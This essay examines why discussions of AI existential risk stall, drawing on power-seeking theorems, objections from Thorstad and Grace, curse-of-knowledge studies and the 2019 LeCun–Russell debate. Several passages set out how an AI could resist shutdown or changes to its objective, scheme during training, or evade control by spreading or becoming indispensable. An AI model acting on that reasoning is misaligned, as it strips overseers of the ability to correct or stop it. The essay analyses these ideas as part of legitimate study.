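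The AI with the reservoir doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to resist being switched off. A listener who lacks this premise tends to think of self-preservation and ambition as products of human evolution, and so expects that a machine that never evolved would have no such reason unless somebody built it in. That is a reasonable thing to expect of instincts.

A small example shows why the formal version of the claim is strong. Suppose an AI can either be shut down or keep running and choose later among three end states, A, B and C. Its reward depends only on the final state, and the rewards for shutdown, A, B and C are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state then has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is the best option in 3 cases out of 4. With 99 end states open instead of three, it would be best in 99 cases out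 of 100.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. Instead of assuming a particular distribution, they consider all the ways of swapping rewards among states. In the example, four different rewards can go to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the other states gets it in 18, which is 3 out of 4 again. They define the power of a state as

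Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, V* is the total reward the system can collect from state s by acting as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The definition subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the system might have, and the fraction at the front stops power from growing without limit when γ is close to 1. If the rewards in the example are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, power is 0.75 with A, B and C open and 0.5 after shutdown. In general, by the theorem, states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards.

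The weak point is the assumption about how the rewards arise. Suppose the developers make shutdown more attractive, so that its reward falls anywhere between 0 and 1 while the rewards for the other three options fall between 0 and 0.5. Avoiding shutdown is now the best option in only 37.5% of cases, even though the AI has the same options as before.

Thorstad shows that the result also depends on how we divide up the states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which an AI can move around in but never leave. If we replace shutdown with nine such states in the small example and draw a reward for each as before, entering Dreamland is best in 9 cases out of 12. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they could say that any sophisticated system would see that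 the nine states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but defenders who make it give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely in the first place.

Thorstad's other main complaint is that swapping rewards tells us little about how any particular system will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the possible swaps favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

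The argument for catastrophe also needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent systems would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is stronger than the claim that systems will seek some power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He concludes that the leading arguments, including the theorem, don't establish the stronger claim, though he doesn't say he has shown it to be false.

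Grace raises a similar doubt by asking whether a takeover would be worth the effort. She wants some good romance in her life, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. A takeover would presumably be easier for a very capable AI, but whether it would be easy enough to become obviously the best move is a factual question that the general argument doesn't answer. She also points out that the time horizon matters, since someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money for better chess lessons.

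The worried side's best reply is that these objections assume the AI has other values that restrain it, or goals that are modest and short-term. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might have no such values, and developers may well want systems that can work on open-ended projects for years. I find this reply fair, but the question then becomes which values and time horizons training is likely to produce.

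### What training leaves open

Training only rewards behaviour, so a system trained on a task may not end up with that task as its goal. Many people assume that it will, or that developers program the goal directly. Similarly, a child whose parents praise a tidy room may come to value tidiness, or may learn to have the room tidy whenever a parent looks in. The parents can't tell which from the inspections alone.

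Experiments with simple systems have produced clear cases of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned the goal of collecting keys, and in places with many keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as quickly as possible where trees were plentiful, and destroyed the forest when researchers put it somewhere new. In both cases the behaviour in training fitted more than one goal, and the difference between those goals appeared only when the surroundings changed.

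*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (2024) argues that behaviour leaves many details of a goal open, so a capable system trained on its behaviour will probably pursue something its developers didn't intend. This is close to what people in the field call a counting argument: many goals are consistent with good behaviour in training, but only a few are goals we want, so we shouldn't expect to get one of those few.

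The most worrying case is scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A system with almost any ambitious long-term goal could have a reason to do this. The goals that produce good behaviour without scheming have to be much more specific, so by a simple count, far more goals could lead to scheming.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same counting argument would wrongly predict that trained neural networks usually fail on new examples, a failure known as overfitting. A network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, and many of them would give useless answers on new examples. In practice, trained networks often do well on them. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, so a count that treats them all as equally likely is a bad guide to which ones it will find.

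Carlsmith replied with an analogy about Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should put a substantial probability on Chinese. That probability shouldn't change much if we learn that he recently chose golf over the cinema in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, but it should if we learn that he loves Mexican food. Carlsmith says he would welcome comparable evidence that training favours systems that don't scheme. He doesn't think the absence of overfitting is such evidence because, for example, training might avoid overfitting by favouring simple solutions, and a schemer might have a simple goal.

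Suppose Bob ate at one of 1,101 restaurants, of which 1,000 are Chinese, 100 are Mexican and 1 is Indian. Counting restaurants alone gives a 91% probability that he ate Chinese food. But if he is 50 times as likely to pick any given Mexican restaurant as any given restaurant of another kind, the weights become 1,000 for Chinese, 5,000 for Mexican and 1 for Indian, and the probability of Chinese falls to 17%. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a count must be combined with how strongly the process favours each option, though Carlsmith is also right that the count still has some force while we know little about what the process favours.

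Grace thinks people may have the wrong sort of error in mind. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future we would find worthless. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. If AI systems learn our values as well as they learn faces, their values might end up close enough to ours. They wouldn't have to be identical, since people's values also differ from each other's.

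She acknowledges that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its developers are looking for, and this is the main exception. The system's real goal could then be almost anything. The face comparison doesn't cover this case, because an image generator isn't hiding a preference for other faces.

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape detection. He doubts that it will be severe enough to cause catastrophe, because developers train capable systems on a far wider range of situations than the agent with the keys ever saw, and no known example is nearly as severe as the argument requires. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* counters the point about range by arguing that a system able to cure cancer or do other new science would have to learn facts and skills that nobody had when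 it was trained, so it would keep meeting situations that its training didn't cover. How its goals would hold up in those situations is an open question that experiments on simple agents in small virtual worlds can't settle.

### Unfamiliar premises and disputed ones

Each of the four premises has a modest version and a strong one. To accept the modest versions, a listener mostly has to learn a concept, and critics who know the subject accept much of their content. Thorstad, for instance, does not dispute that power is useful for many goals or that training sometimes produces the wrong goal. The case for catastrophe requires something closer to the strong versions, which he and Grace dispute.

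| Subject | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A process can reach rare, high-scoring outcomes without wanting them | Future AI systems will pursue outcomes persistently enough to be dangerous |
| Intelligence and goals | High intelligence could go with almost any goal | Highly capable systems are likely to have goals that are bad for us |
| Power | Staying in operation and gaining resources help with most goals | Many systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity |
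| Training | Good behaviour in training can come from more than one goal | Training will often produce goals far enough from ours to cause a catastrophe |

Listeners can also understand a premise and still dispute it. Grace, for example, doubts that a much more intelligent system would overpower us. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person in modern America, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from what other people have discovered and shared, so individual intelligence may count for less than the argument assumes. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. She guesses that AI systems would be good at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which weakens her objection. But they might also lack money, legal rights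 and anyone's trust.

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human welfare exactly, and they can do things that no individual can. Yet we don't generally expect them to wipe us out. Someone could reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or single-minded enough. Grace is open to such replies, but she wants people who make the argument about AI to state them, since the argument then depends on them as premises. After going through all the gaps, she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

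A listener who has never met the modest versions of these premises needs them explained before they can judge the strong ones. But a speaker can easily explain a modest version, see the listener nod, and carry on as though the listener had agreed to the strong one. If the listener then rejects the conclusion, explaining the modest version again won't help, because they already accept it.

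## How speaker and listener misjudge each other and the exchange repeats

Arguments about AI also stall when the speaker never explains a premise. The speaker gives the last step of the argument, the listener objects, and the speaker repeats that step.

Suppose the speaker says that an AI far more capable than people would probably take control away from us. The speaker hasn't explained why it would want to, so the listener assumes the reason is ambition, as it might be for a person. They object that a computer has no ambition unless somebody builds it in, which is a sensible objection to the argument they think they heard. But the speaker said nothing about ambition and stopped thinking of AI in those terms years ago, so the listener seems to them not to be trying. The speaker repeats, perhaps with more feeling, that the system would be far more capable than we are. The listener hears more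 confidence but no new reason, and decides that the speaker is overconfident.

The biologist and the audience in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* misjudge each other, though neither is being unreasonable given what they believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the listener is obstinate. The speaker also thinks an obstinate person would have an 80% chance of rejecting a good argument they had understood, and a reasonable person a 10% chance. After one rejection, the speaker should think there is a 67% chance that the listener is obstinate, and after a second, treated as independent, a 94% chance. If the speaker realised that the listener had never received the argument, they would expect a reasonable person to reject it as often as an obstinate one, and their opinion of the listener wouldn't change. The listener can reason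 in the same way about the speaker, because people who repeat a claim without giving a reason often don't have one.

The cycle therefore continues as long as both people mistakenly believe that the listener has understood the argument. Psychologists have tested how often people make this mistake, mostly with messages much simpler than an argument about AI.

### What speakers expect listeners to understand

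In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified 3 of the 120 songs, though the tappers had predicted half. The listeners heard only knocking, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads.

Newton never published this widely cited study, so most accounts of it are second-hand. The size of the tappers' error is also a poor guide to conversations about AI, because tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, while words leave out much less of an argument.

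Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured a similar error in a task where accuracy earned money. They gave 51 students financial reports on eight real but little-known companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Later, other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure included and guessed the first group's average prediction. They needed to ignore the actual figure, but their guesses were biased towards it. Students who hadn't seen the 1980 figures guessed the first group's predictions without systematic error, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused the bias.

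Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a simple formula:

guess about the others = w × what actually happened + (1 − w) × what the others predicted

A person with w = 0 sets their extra knowledge aside completely, and a person with w = 1 assumes everyone shares it. If the first group predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, someone with w = 0.5 would guess that the first group had predicted $3.50.

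One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how this could happen. Its report included a remark that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Someone who knows this will think the remark was the key to the report and will expect other readers to have spotted it. Similarly, someone who already accepts the argument about misaligned AI may think a passing mention of training explains everything.

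The formula also gives a rough idea of what a speaker would expect from repeating the last step. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a better last step raised the speaker's own credence in the conclusion by 0.29 and the listener's by 0.06. A speaker with w = 0.5 would expect the listener to move by about 0.17, nearly three times as far as they do. (Camerer and colleagues were studying knowledge, and a speaker's premise about AI may be false, but the person who holds it will presumably treat it as knowledge.)

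Students who earned money for accuracy still showed the bias, and those who also learned the right answer after each guess did no better. One of these groups had only 19 students and the other 13, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from feedback. The bias fell by about half when groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently in part because the less biased students traded more often. Two people arguing about AI have no comparable market to correct their bias.

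People also seem not to realise that extra knowledge can make it harder to predict how uninformed people will perform. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants valued extra information when making such predictions, even when having it lowered their earnings.

Tappers can't do much to make a song clearer, but speakers can choose their emphasis and tone. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested whether this helps. Speakers read aloud sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", tried to convey one meaning, and then judged whether the listener had understood it. They knew the sentences were ambiguous, but many trusted their intonation to make the meaning clear.

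Schonwlad's article for the university's news office, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that listeners in 40 pairs misunderstood speakers 39% of the time. It also says that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they had failed 46% of the time. That doesn't fit the other figures, but 46% would fit as the share of failures that speakers mistook for successes. If they also mistook 12% of their successes for failures, as the article seems to mean, they expected to succeed about 72% of the time and actually succeeded 61%, an overestimate far smaller than the tappers'.

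Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning but hadn't done the talking. These people did not systematically overestimate how much the listener understood, so knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why speakers do. Keysar suggests that speakers feel in control of the outcome, much as people who pick their own lottery numbers feel more likely to win. If the same is true of arguments, a bystander who knows the case for AI risk might notice that an explanation has failed before the person giving it does.

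Some experiments on the curse of knowledge have not held up well, including one that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007. In it, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to a different container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it was in a different container.

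In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven versions of this experiment with about 3,000 people in total. They estimate the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original, and doubt that it matters much in real life. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* also lists a failed replication from a collection of student projects.

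Readers of the story can easily allow for Vicki's ignorance, because she lacks one fact and they all know which one. A speaker who has left out a premise usually doesn't know that anything is missing, so they are probably more like the tappers, or the speakers with the ambiguous sentences. This is a guess, because none of these experiments asked anyone to explain a multi-step argument.

### When both sides think they have understood

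A listener could stop the cycle by saying "I'm lost", but people often don't know when they are lost. If the speaker and listener both wrongly think the listener has understood, neither has a reason to check. Yudkowsky called this the double illusion of transparency in the title of another 2007 essay.

Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, measured this misjudgment in both speakers and listeners. They sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and gave one person in each pair 12 ambiguous phrases to say, each with four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question or a hint that the other person had been unfaithful. Americans who knew no Chinese then listened to recordings and chose from the same four meanings in English.

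In 61% of the Mandarin-speaking pairs' exchanges, both speaker and listener believed they had succeeded, but in nearly half of those cases the listener had chosen the wrong meaning. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, so doubt was a poor sign of misunderstanding. The study also replicates Keysar and Henly's result for speakers, but Keysar worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

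Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that partial familiarity with a language makes listeners overestimate their understanding more. Italians listened to phrases in either Spanish or a dialect of Chinese and guessed what the speaker meant. They did better with Spanish, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. All of them saw a written translation of each phrase, so those who heard Chinese also knew what the words meant. Mandarin speakers, in turn, overestimated their understanding more when they heard the Chinese dialect than when they heard Spanish.

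| | Speaker's estimate of success | Listener's estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's tapped songs | 50% | | 2.5% |
| Keysar and Henly's ambiguous sentences | about 72% | | 61% |
| Lau and colleagues, same language | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| Lau and colleagues, no shared language | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Ren and colleagues, Italians hearing Chinese | | 54% | 26% |
| Ren and colleagues, Italians hearing Spanish | | 80% | 40% |
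| Ren and colleagues, Spaniards hearing Spanish | | 89% | 42% |

We would expect some of this overestimation on any hard test. People who are right 42% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, have much more room to overestimate their score than to underestimate it. But this can't explain why the Italians overestimated more with Spanish, which they found easier.

Arguments about AI use many words that listeners already know, such as "goal" and "power". If these words create the same false confidence as a familiar-sounding language, they could do more harm than jargon. Someone who hears "instrumental convergence" for the first time will probably ask what it means, but is unlikely to ask what the speaker means by "goal".

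Real conversations differ from these experiments because people can ask questions. Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to lectures, emails and other one-way messages, and only tentatively to conversation. But people can misunderstand questions and answers too. Lau and colleagues give the example of Y. Bassok, who was booking a ticket by phone. The travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. When he said "Y", she heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He understood the mistake and spelled out his surname. The agent apparently took the last two letters for "OK", because the ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass.

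They also describe a study of hospital doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor missed what the outgoing one considered the most important information, yet both thought the handover had gone well. These doctors were talking to each other, shared years of training and had good reason to be careful.

### Four common objections and their informed versions

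A listener's objection is often a good clue to the premise they have filled in. Four objections are especially common in arguments about AI. The simple version of each loses most of its force once the speaker supplies the missing premise, but a listener can accept that premise and still hold a more informed version.

A listener who says "We can switch it off" is right about every machine most of us have owned, but lacks the premise that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A system with an unintended goal would therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It could do so without force, by behaving well until it was running in too many places to stop, or by becoming so useful that nobody wanted to stop it.

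A listener who accepts this can reply that an AI might have a reason to resist shutdown but be unable to. Developers will build weaker systems before stronger ones, and a weak system that tries to resist will presumably fail where people can see it. Developers could also make resistance less attractive by giving shutdown a higher reward. The two sides now disagree about whether the first serious attempt would come from a system weak enough to fail, and repeating that the AI would have a reason to survive doesn't help settle that.

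People who say "it will do what it is told" usually picture a programmer typing in instructions. They lack the premise that training rewards behaviour, and that more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. But sometimes the speaker has the wrong picture. A language model often understands what a person wants, as Thorstad found when he asked one about curing cancer, so a speaker who describes AI as a genie that takes every wish literally is describing something quite different.

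The informed version starts from there. Developers train these systems to follow instructions as people mean them, across an enormous range of requests, so a lasting tendency to do so may be exactly what training produces. To answer this, the speaker needs evidence that training tends to produce something else. (A listener could also accept that an AI will do what it is told and worry about who will be telling it.)

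The listener who says that something so clever would know better usually assumes that a system that understands what people value will also care about them. The con artist in the previous section shows why it might not. Some philosophers can still defend the objection, because they think that sincere moral judgements always motivate the one who makes them. In another version of the objection, which doesn't depend on morality, a clever system might know better than to start a conflict it could lose, especially if it could get most of what it wanted by cooperating. This version becomes less reassuring as the system becomes more likely to win.

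The last objection comes from the conversation at the end of the first section, where the listener says, "It could simply turn out kind; I don't see why that couldn't happen." This listener hasn't heard why kind goals might be rare, or why developers might be unable to pick one out. The objection is correct as a statement about what is possible, and arguing that kindness is unlikely doesn't contradict it. The informed version makes the stronger claim that the system will *probably* turn out kind, or close enough. Someone might believe this because training favours some goals far more than a simple count of possible goals would suggest, or because AI systems could learn human values as reliably as they learn faces. Both sides then need the same evidence about which goals training produces.

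A speaker can test whether a listener lacks a premise or rejects its importance by stating the premise and seeing whether the objection changes. A listener who lacked it should drop or revise the objection, while one who already knew it will probably say so, perhaps with some irritation.

### The 2019 debate on instrumental convergence

LeCun reacted in the second way in a 2019 Facebook argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce this drive "any more than horns do".

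This is a fair reply to someone who imagines power-hungry machines, but researchers who worry about misaligned AI mostly don't. Elliot Olds made this point in the first comment, arguing that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist being shut down and seek power because both would help it make more money. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this.

Stuart Russell then made the point mathematically. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button lets the robot switch the human off instead. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would interfere with probability p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above zero, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

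The result is correct, but it assumes that pressing the button costs the robot nothing. Let c be what the robot would expect to lose by pressing it, for instance because other people would retaliate, and let h be a penalty that the designers have added for harming a person. The robot then does better by pressing only if

p > c + h

Russell's example sets both c and h to zero. He said nobody could answer his point because it was a simple mathematical observation, and nobody could fault the mathematics. Most of what his opponents said next was about how large c or h is in the real world.

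Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
- Any competent designer would be able to add new terms to the objective later, to prevent bad behaviour that nobody had foreseen.
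- Even a super-intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine, designed only to stop the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

All five objections start from agreement that the robot in Russell's example would press the button, so they are informed, and the dispute from here on is largely real. LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people could build super-intelligent machines and were still foolish enough to give them bad objectives.

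His answers vary in strength. His answer about delivered coffee works for a task that ends, but the task of Olds's stock-market system would never end. The one about a second machine depends on LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones, and he offered no evidence that this would hold for machines more intelligent than people. His argument about safeguards is the best, because safeguards directly affect h.

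By this time, though, each man had formed a view of the other. LeCun quoted a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Russell had said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun took this as being called stupid. Russell had thought LeCun obstinate, much as the speaker in the cycle thinks the listener is.

Zador asked who said that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that killing people would be risky for a robot that wasn't all-powerful, because the others would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 would not be 4 if one of the 2s were a 3. He was defending his example, where retaliation doesn't exist, while Zador was asking whether the example resembled the world, so both could be right without having answered each other. They were also discussing different acts, because Russell's robot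 switches off one human and Zador was now talking about killing all humans.

Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have harmless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. They had different ideas of what they were trying to prevent. Zador saw the danger as robots killing people, so the force field solved the problem for him, while Russell considered losing control of the robot a disaster in itself.

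In the next exchange, Russell and LeCun each complained that the other was "completely missing the point". Russell said that dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on building in emotions, so saying that nobody needed to build them in was no answer. LeCun replied that simple terms in the objective would prevent such behaviour, so arguing that emotions of survival would inevitably lead to it was beside the point. But Russell had never argued that, and had denied it twice. This part of LeCun's reply addressed a premise that Russell didn't hold, while the part about simple terms was a real disagreement.

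LeCun added that worrying about AI without safeguards was like worrying about cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with our values. This objection partly misses Russell's argument, because he had never said that anyone would do it on purpose. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell replied that we build misaligned machines all the time, such as social media systems that choose content to maximize clicks.

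LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and changed the objective, as societies do with laws.

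They agreed about what had happened at Facebook but drew opposite lessons from it, like the two testers in the earlier example who watched the same AI behave well. One assumed that people will still be able to correct future systems, which makes the story reassuring. The other assumed that a much more capable system could prevent the correction, in which case the story mainly shows how easily people choose the wrong objective to begin with.

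LeCun also raised a doubt that did not stem from misunderstanding. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that a future system that pursued a fixed objective more successfully would be a problem, and that people could see this without knowing how it would work. LeCun replied that developers trained the systems of the day in advance, and that the systems then carried out their tasks without referring to the objective, so they could not depart from what they had learned. He was distinguishing the two senses of optimisation, training a system and the search a finished system might carry out. In 2019 that was a strong point about existing AI, but Russell was talking about what would happen as AI improved.

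Bengio did the most to keep the discussion on track. He summarised both sides and concluded that the question was whether people could handle misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk is tolerable, and supplying a missing premise about optimisation would not resolve that part.

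Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about power with colleagues, reviewed the debate on his site, turntrout. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought everyone should have been debating how likely it is, given what we believe about the world and an AI's likely objectives, that seeking power would be its best option or that it would learn to seek power. In the formula, this is how often p would be greater than c + h for the systems people are likely to build. Russell had shown that it could be, and Zador thought that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best plan, but nobody tried to estimate how often p would be greater.

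Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives have to be changeable, and people must change them when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives.

The word "somehow" suggests that one premise was still missing. A system pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of that goal if people replace it with a different one, so the system has the same kind of reason to prevent changes to its objective as to prevent being switched off. Bengio came close to stating this when he said that very capable systems might foil our attempts to set their objectives, but he didn't say why they would. LeCun might well have had an answer, since he had already pointed out that people can physically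 modify a machine's firmware, and he told Bengio that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives for us.

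## What "I don't see why that couldn't happen" does and does not show

When LeCun wrote "(somehow) un-modifiable", he seemed to mean that he could see no way for an AI's objective to become un-modifiable. A listener who says "I don't see why that couldn't happen" about a benevolent AI can see nothing that would prevent it. Both are describing what they can see, and how much that tells anyone else about AI depends on how likely they were to notice a way or an obstacle if one existed.

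### Three things a listener might mean

The listener might be claiming that a kind AI is possible, which leaves open how probable it is. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both agree with that claim.

Or the listener might be reporting that they looked for an obstacle and didn't find one. That is probably true, but it describes the listener's search, and it is good evidence that no obstacle exists only if the listener was in a position to find one.

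The listener might also expect a kind AI until the speaker proves that one is impossible. Hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks a kind AI is impossible, so a speaker who tries to prove it ends up defending a claim they never made.

In conversation, people slide from saying that an outcome is possible to treating it as likely. A listener can start by accepting that a kind AI is possible, which nobody disputes, and end up expecting one without having given any reason to. A pessimist can do the same by saying "I don't see why it couldn't take over" and then treating a takeover as likely until somebody proves otherwise.

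### Imagining a kind AI

In a 1993 account by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, someone finds a claim conceivable if they can imagine a world that they think would make it true. They find it inconceivable if every world they can imagine seems to make it false. Many claims fall in between, so failing to find a claim inconceivable is much easier than conceiving it.

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and most of us see nothing to stop some enormous even number from being an exception. But we haven't imagined a world that contains an exception. To do that, we would need a particular number and some grasp of why no two primes add up to it, and if the conjecture is true, no such number exists.

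Peter van Inwagen thinks people often believe they have conceived something when they have only failed to rule it out. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote his example of transparent iron in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. Someone might picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up what looks like a chunk of glass. Van Inwagen says this person has not yet imagined a world with transparent iron, because nothing in the picture settles what the chunk is. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) notes that the same picture would fit a group of scientists playing a joke. Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron, a person would need the level of detail a physicist uses to explain superconductivity.

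Someone who pictures a wise and gentle computer ending a war has imagined the outcome but not how it came about. The picture would look the same if the computer were only being gentle until it no longer needed us. People who picture robots ruling a ruined city have usually also left out how the robots won.

Van Inwagen trusts our judgements about nearby possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but doubts our judgements about possibilities far from everyday life. He compares people who trust the second kind to people before modern science, who could judge the distance to a tree and so felt sure of their guesses about the distance to the sun. He also imagines a map that marks some islands "uninhabitable", but not necessarily all that are, so an unmarked island may still be uninhabitable. Similarly, a listener who finds no contradiction in the idea of a kind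 AI can't conclude much from that.

Other philosophers think he goes too far. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that his argument would also undermine our everyday judgements, presumably because we rarely spell those out in full detail either. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out that he relies on a disputed thesis about possible worlds, but they defend a weaker conclusion that they think still supports his warning about method. *Conceivability as an Inductive Guide to Possibility* argues from the track record that things that seem conceivable at first seldom turn out to be incoherent, and that those that do usually involve a complicated story. This record supports simple judgements, such as that an apple could be in a basket, more than it supports judgements about how a machine could acquire its goals.

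Wright (2018) argues in *Counter-Conceivability Again* that conceivability is a good guide to what is possible only when our concepts are adequate to the nature of the thing we are imagining. Otherwise we may clearly imagine something impossible. For example, someone who doesn't know that water contains hydrogen can easily imagine water without any. Inferential distance can create the same problem in arguments about AI. A listener who thinks that developers type in an AI's goals can just as easily imagine them typing in kindness.

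Some philosophers require less for conceiving. *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* (2005) describes an account on which someone conceives that Al Gore will win the 2008 election if they consider the idea, detect no contradiction in it and therefore believe that it is possible. Anyone can conceive of a kind AI in this sense. But Gore didn't run in 2008, and finding no contradiction in his victory didn't show how likely it was. The argument about AI concerns what developers' methods are likely to produce, so even a listener who imagined a kind AI in perfect detail would have shown only that one is possible.

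### When seeing no obstacle is evidence

In a debate about God, Stephen Wykstra worked out a test for whether failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there. William Rowe had described a fawn that suffers for days after a forest fire. Rowe argued that we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this, so there probably isn't one. Wykstra replied that if God existed, his reasons would often be beyond us, so we should expect to see no such good whether or not one exists.

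He compares Rowe to a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to use it. The patient should object, because nobody can see a virus on a needle. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, put the test as a probability. An observation E can be strong evidence for a hypothesis H only if

P(E | not H) < 0.5

In the AI case, H is "there is no obstacle" and E is "I looked and saw none". The test is whether the person would probably have seen an obstacle if there had been one.

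Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer starts at even odds that there is a real obstacle to AI turning out kind. The newcomer would miss a real obstacle 90% of the time and never imagines one that isn't there. After looking and seeing none, their credence that an obstacle exists should be

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

An expert who would miss a real obstacle only 20% of the time, and who finds none, should lower their probability that one exists from 50% to 17%. The result also depends on the starting probability, as the table shows.

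| Chance of missing a real obstacle | Credence in an obstacle, starting from 50% | Credence in an obstacle, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 78% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |
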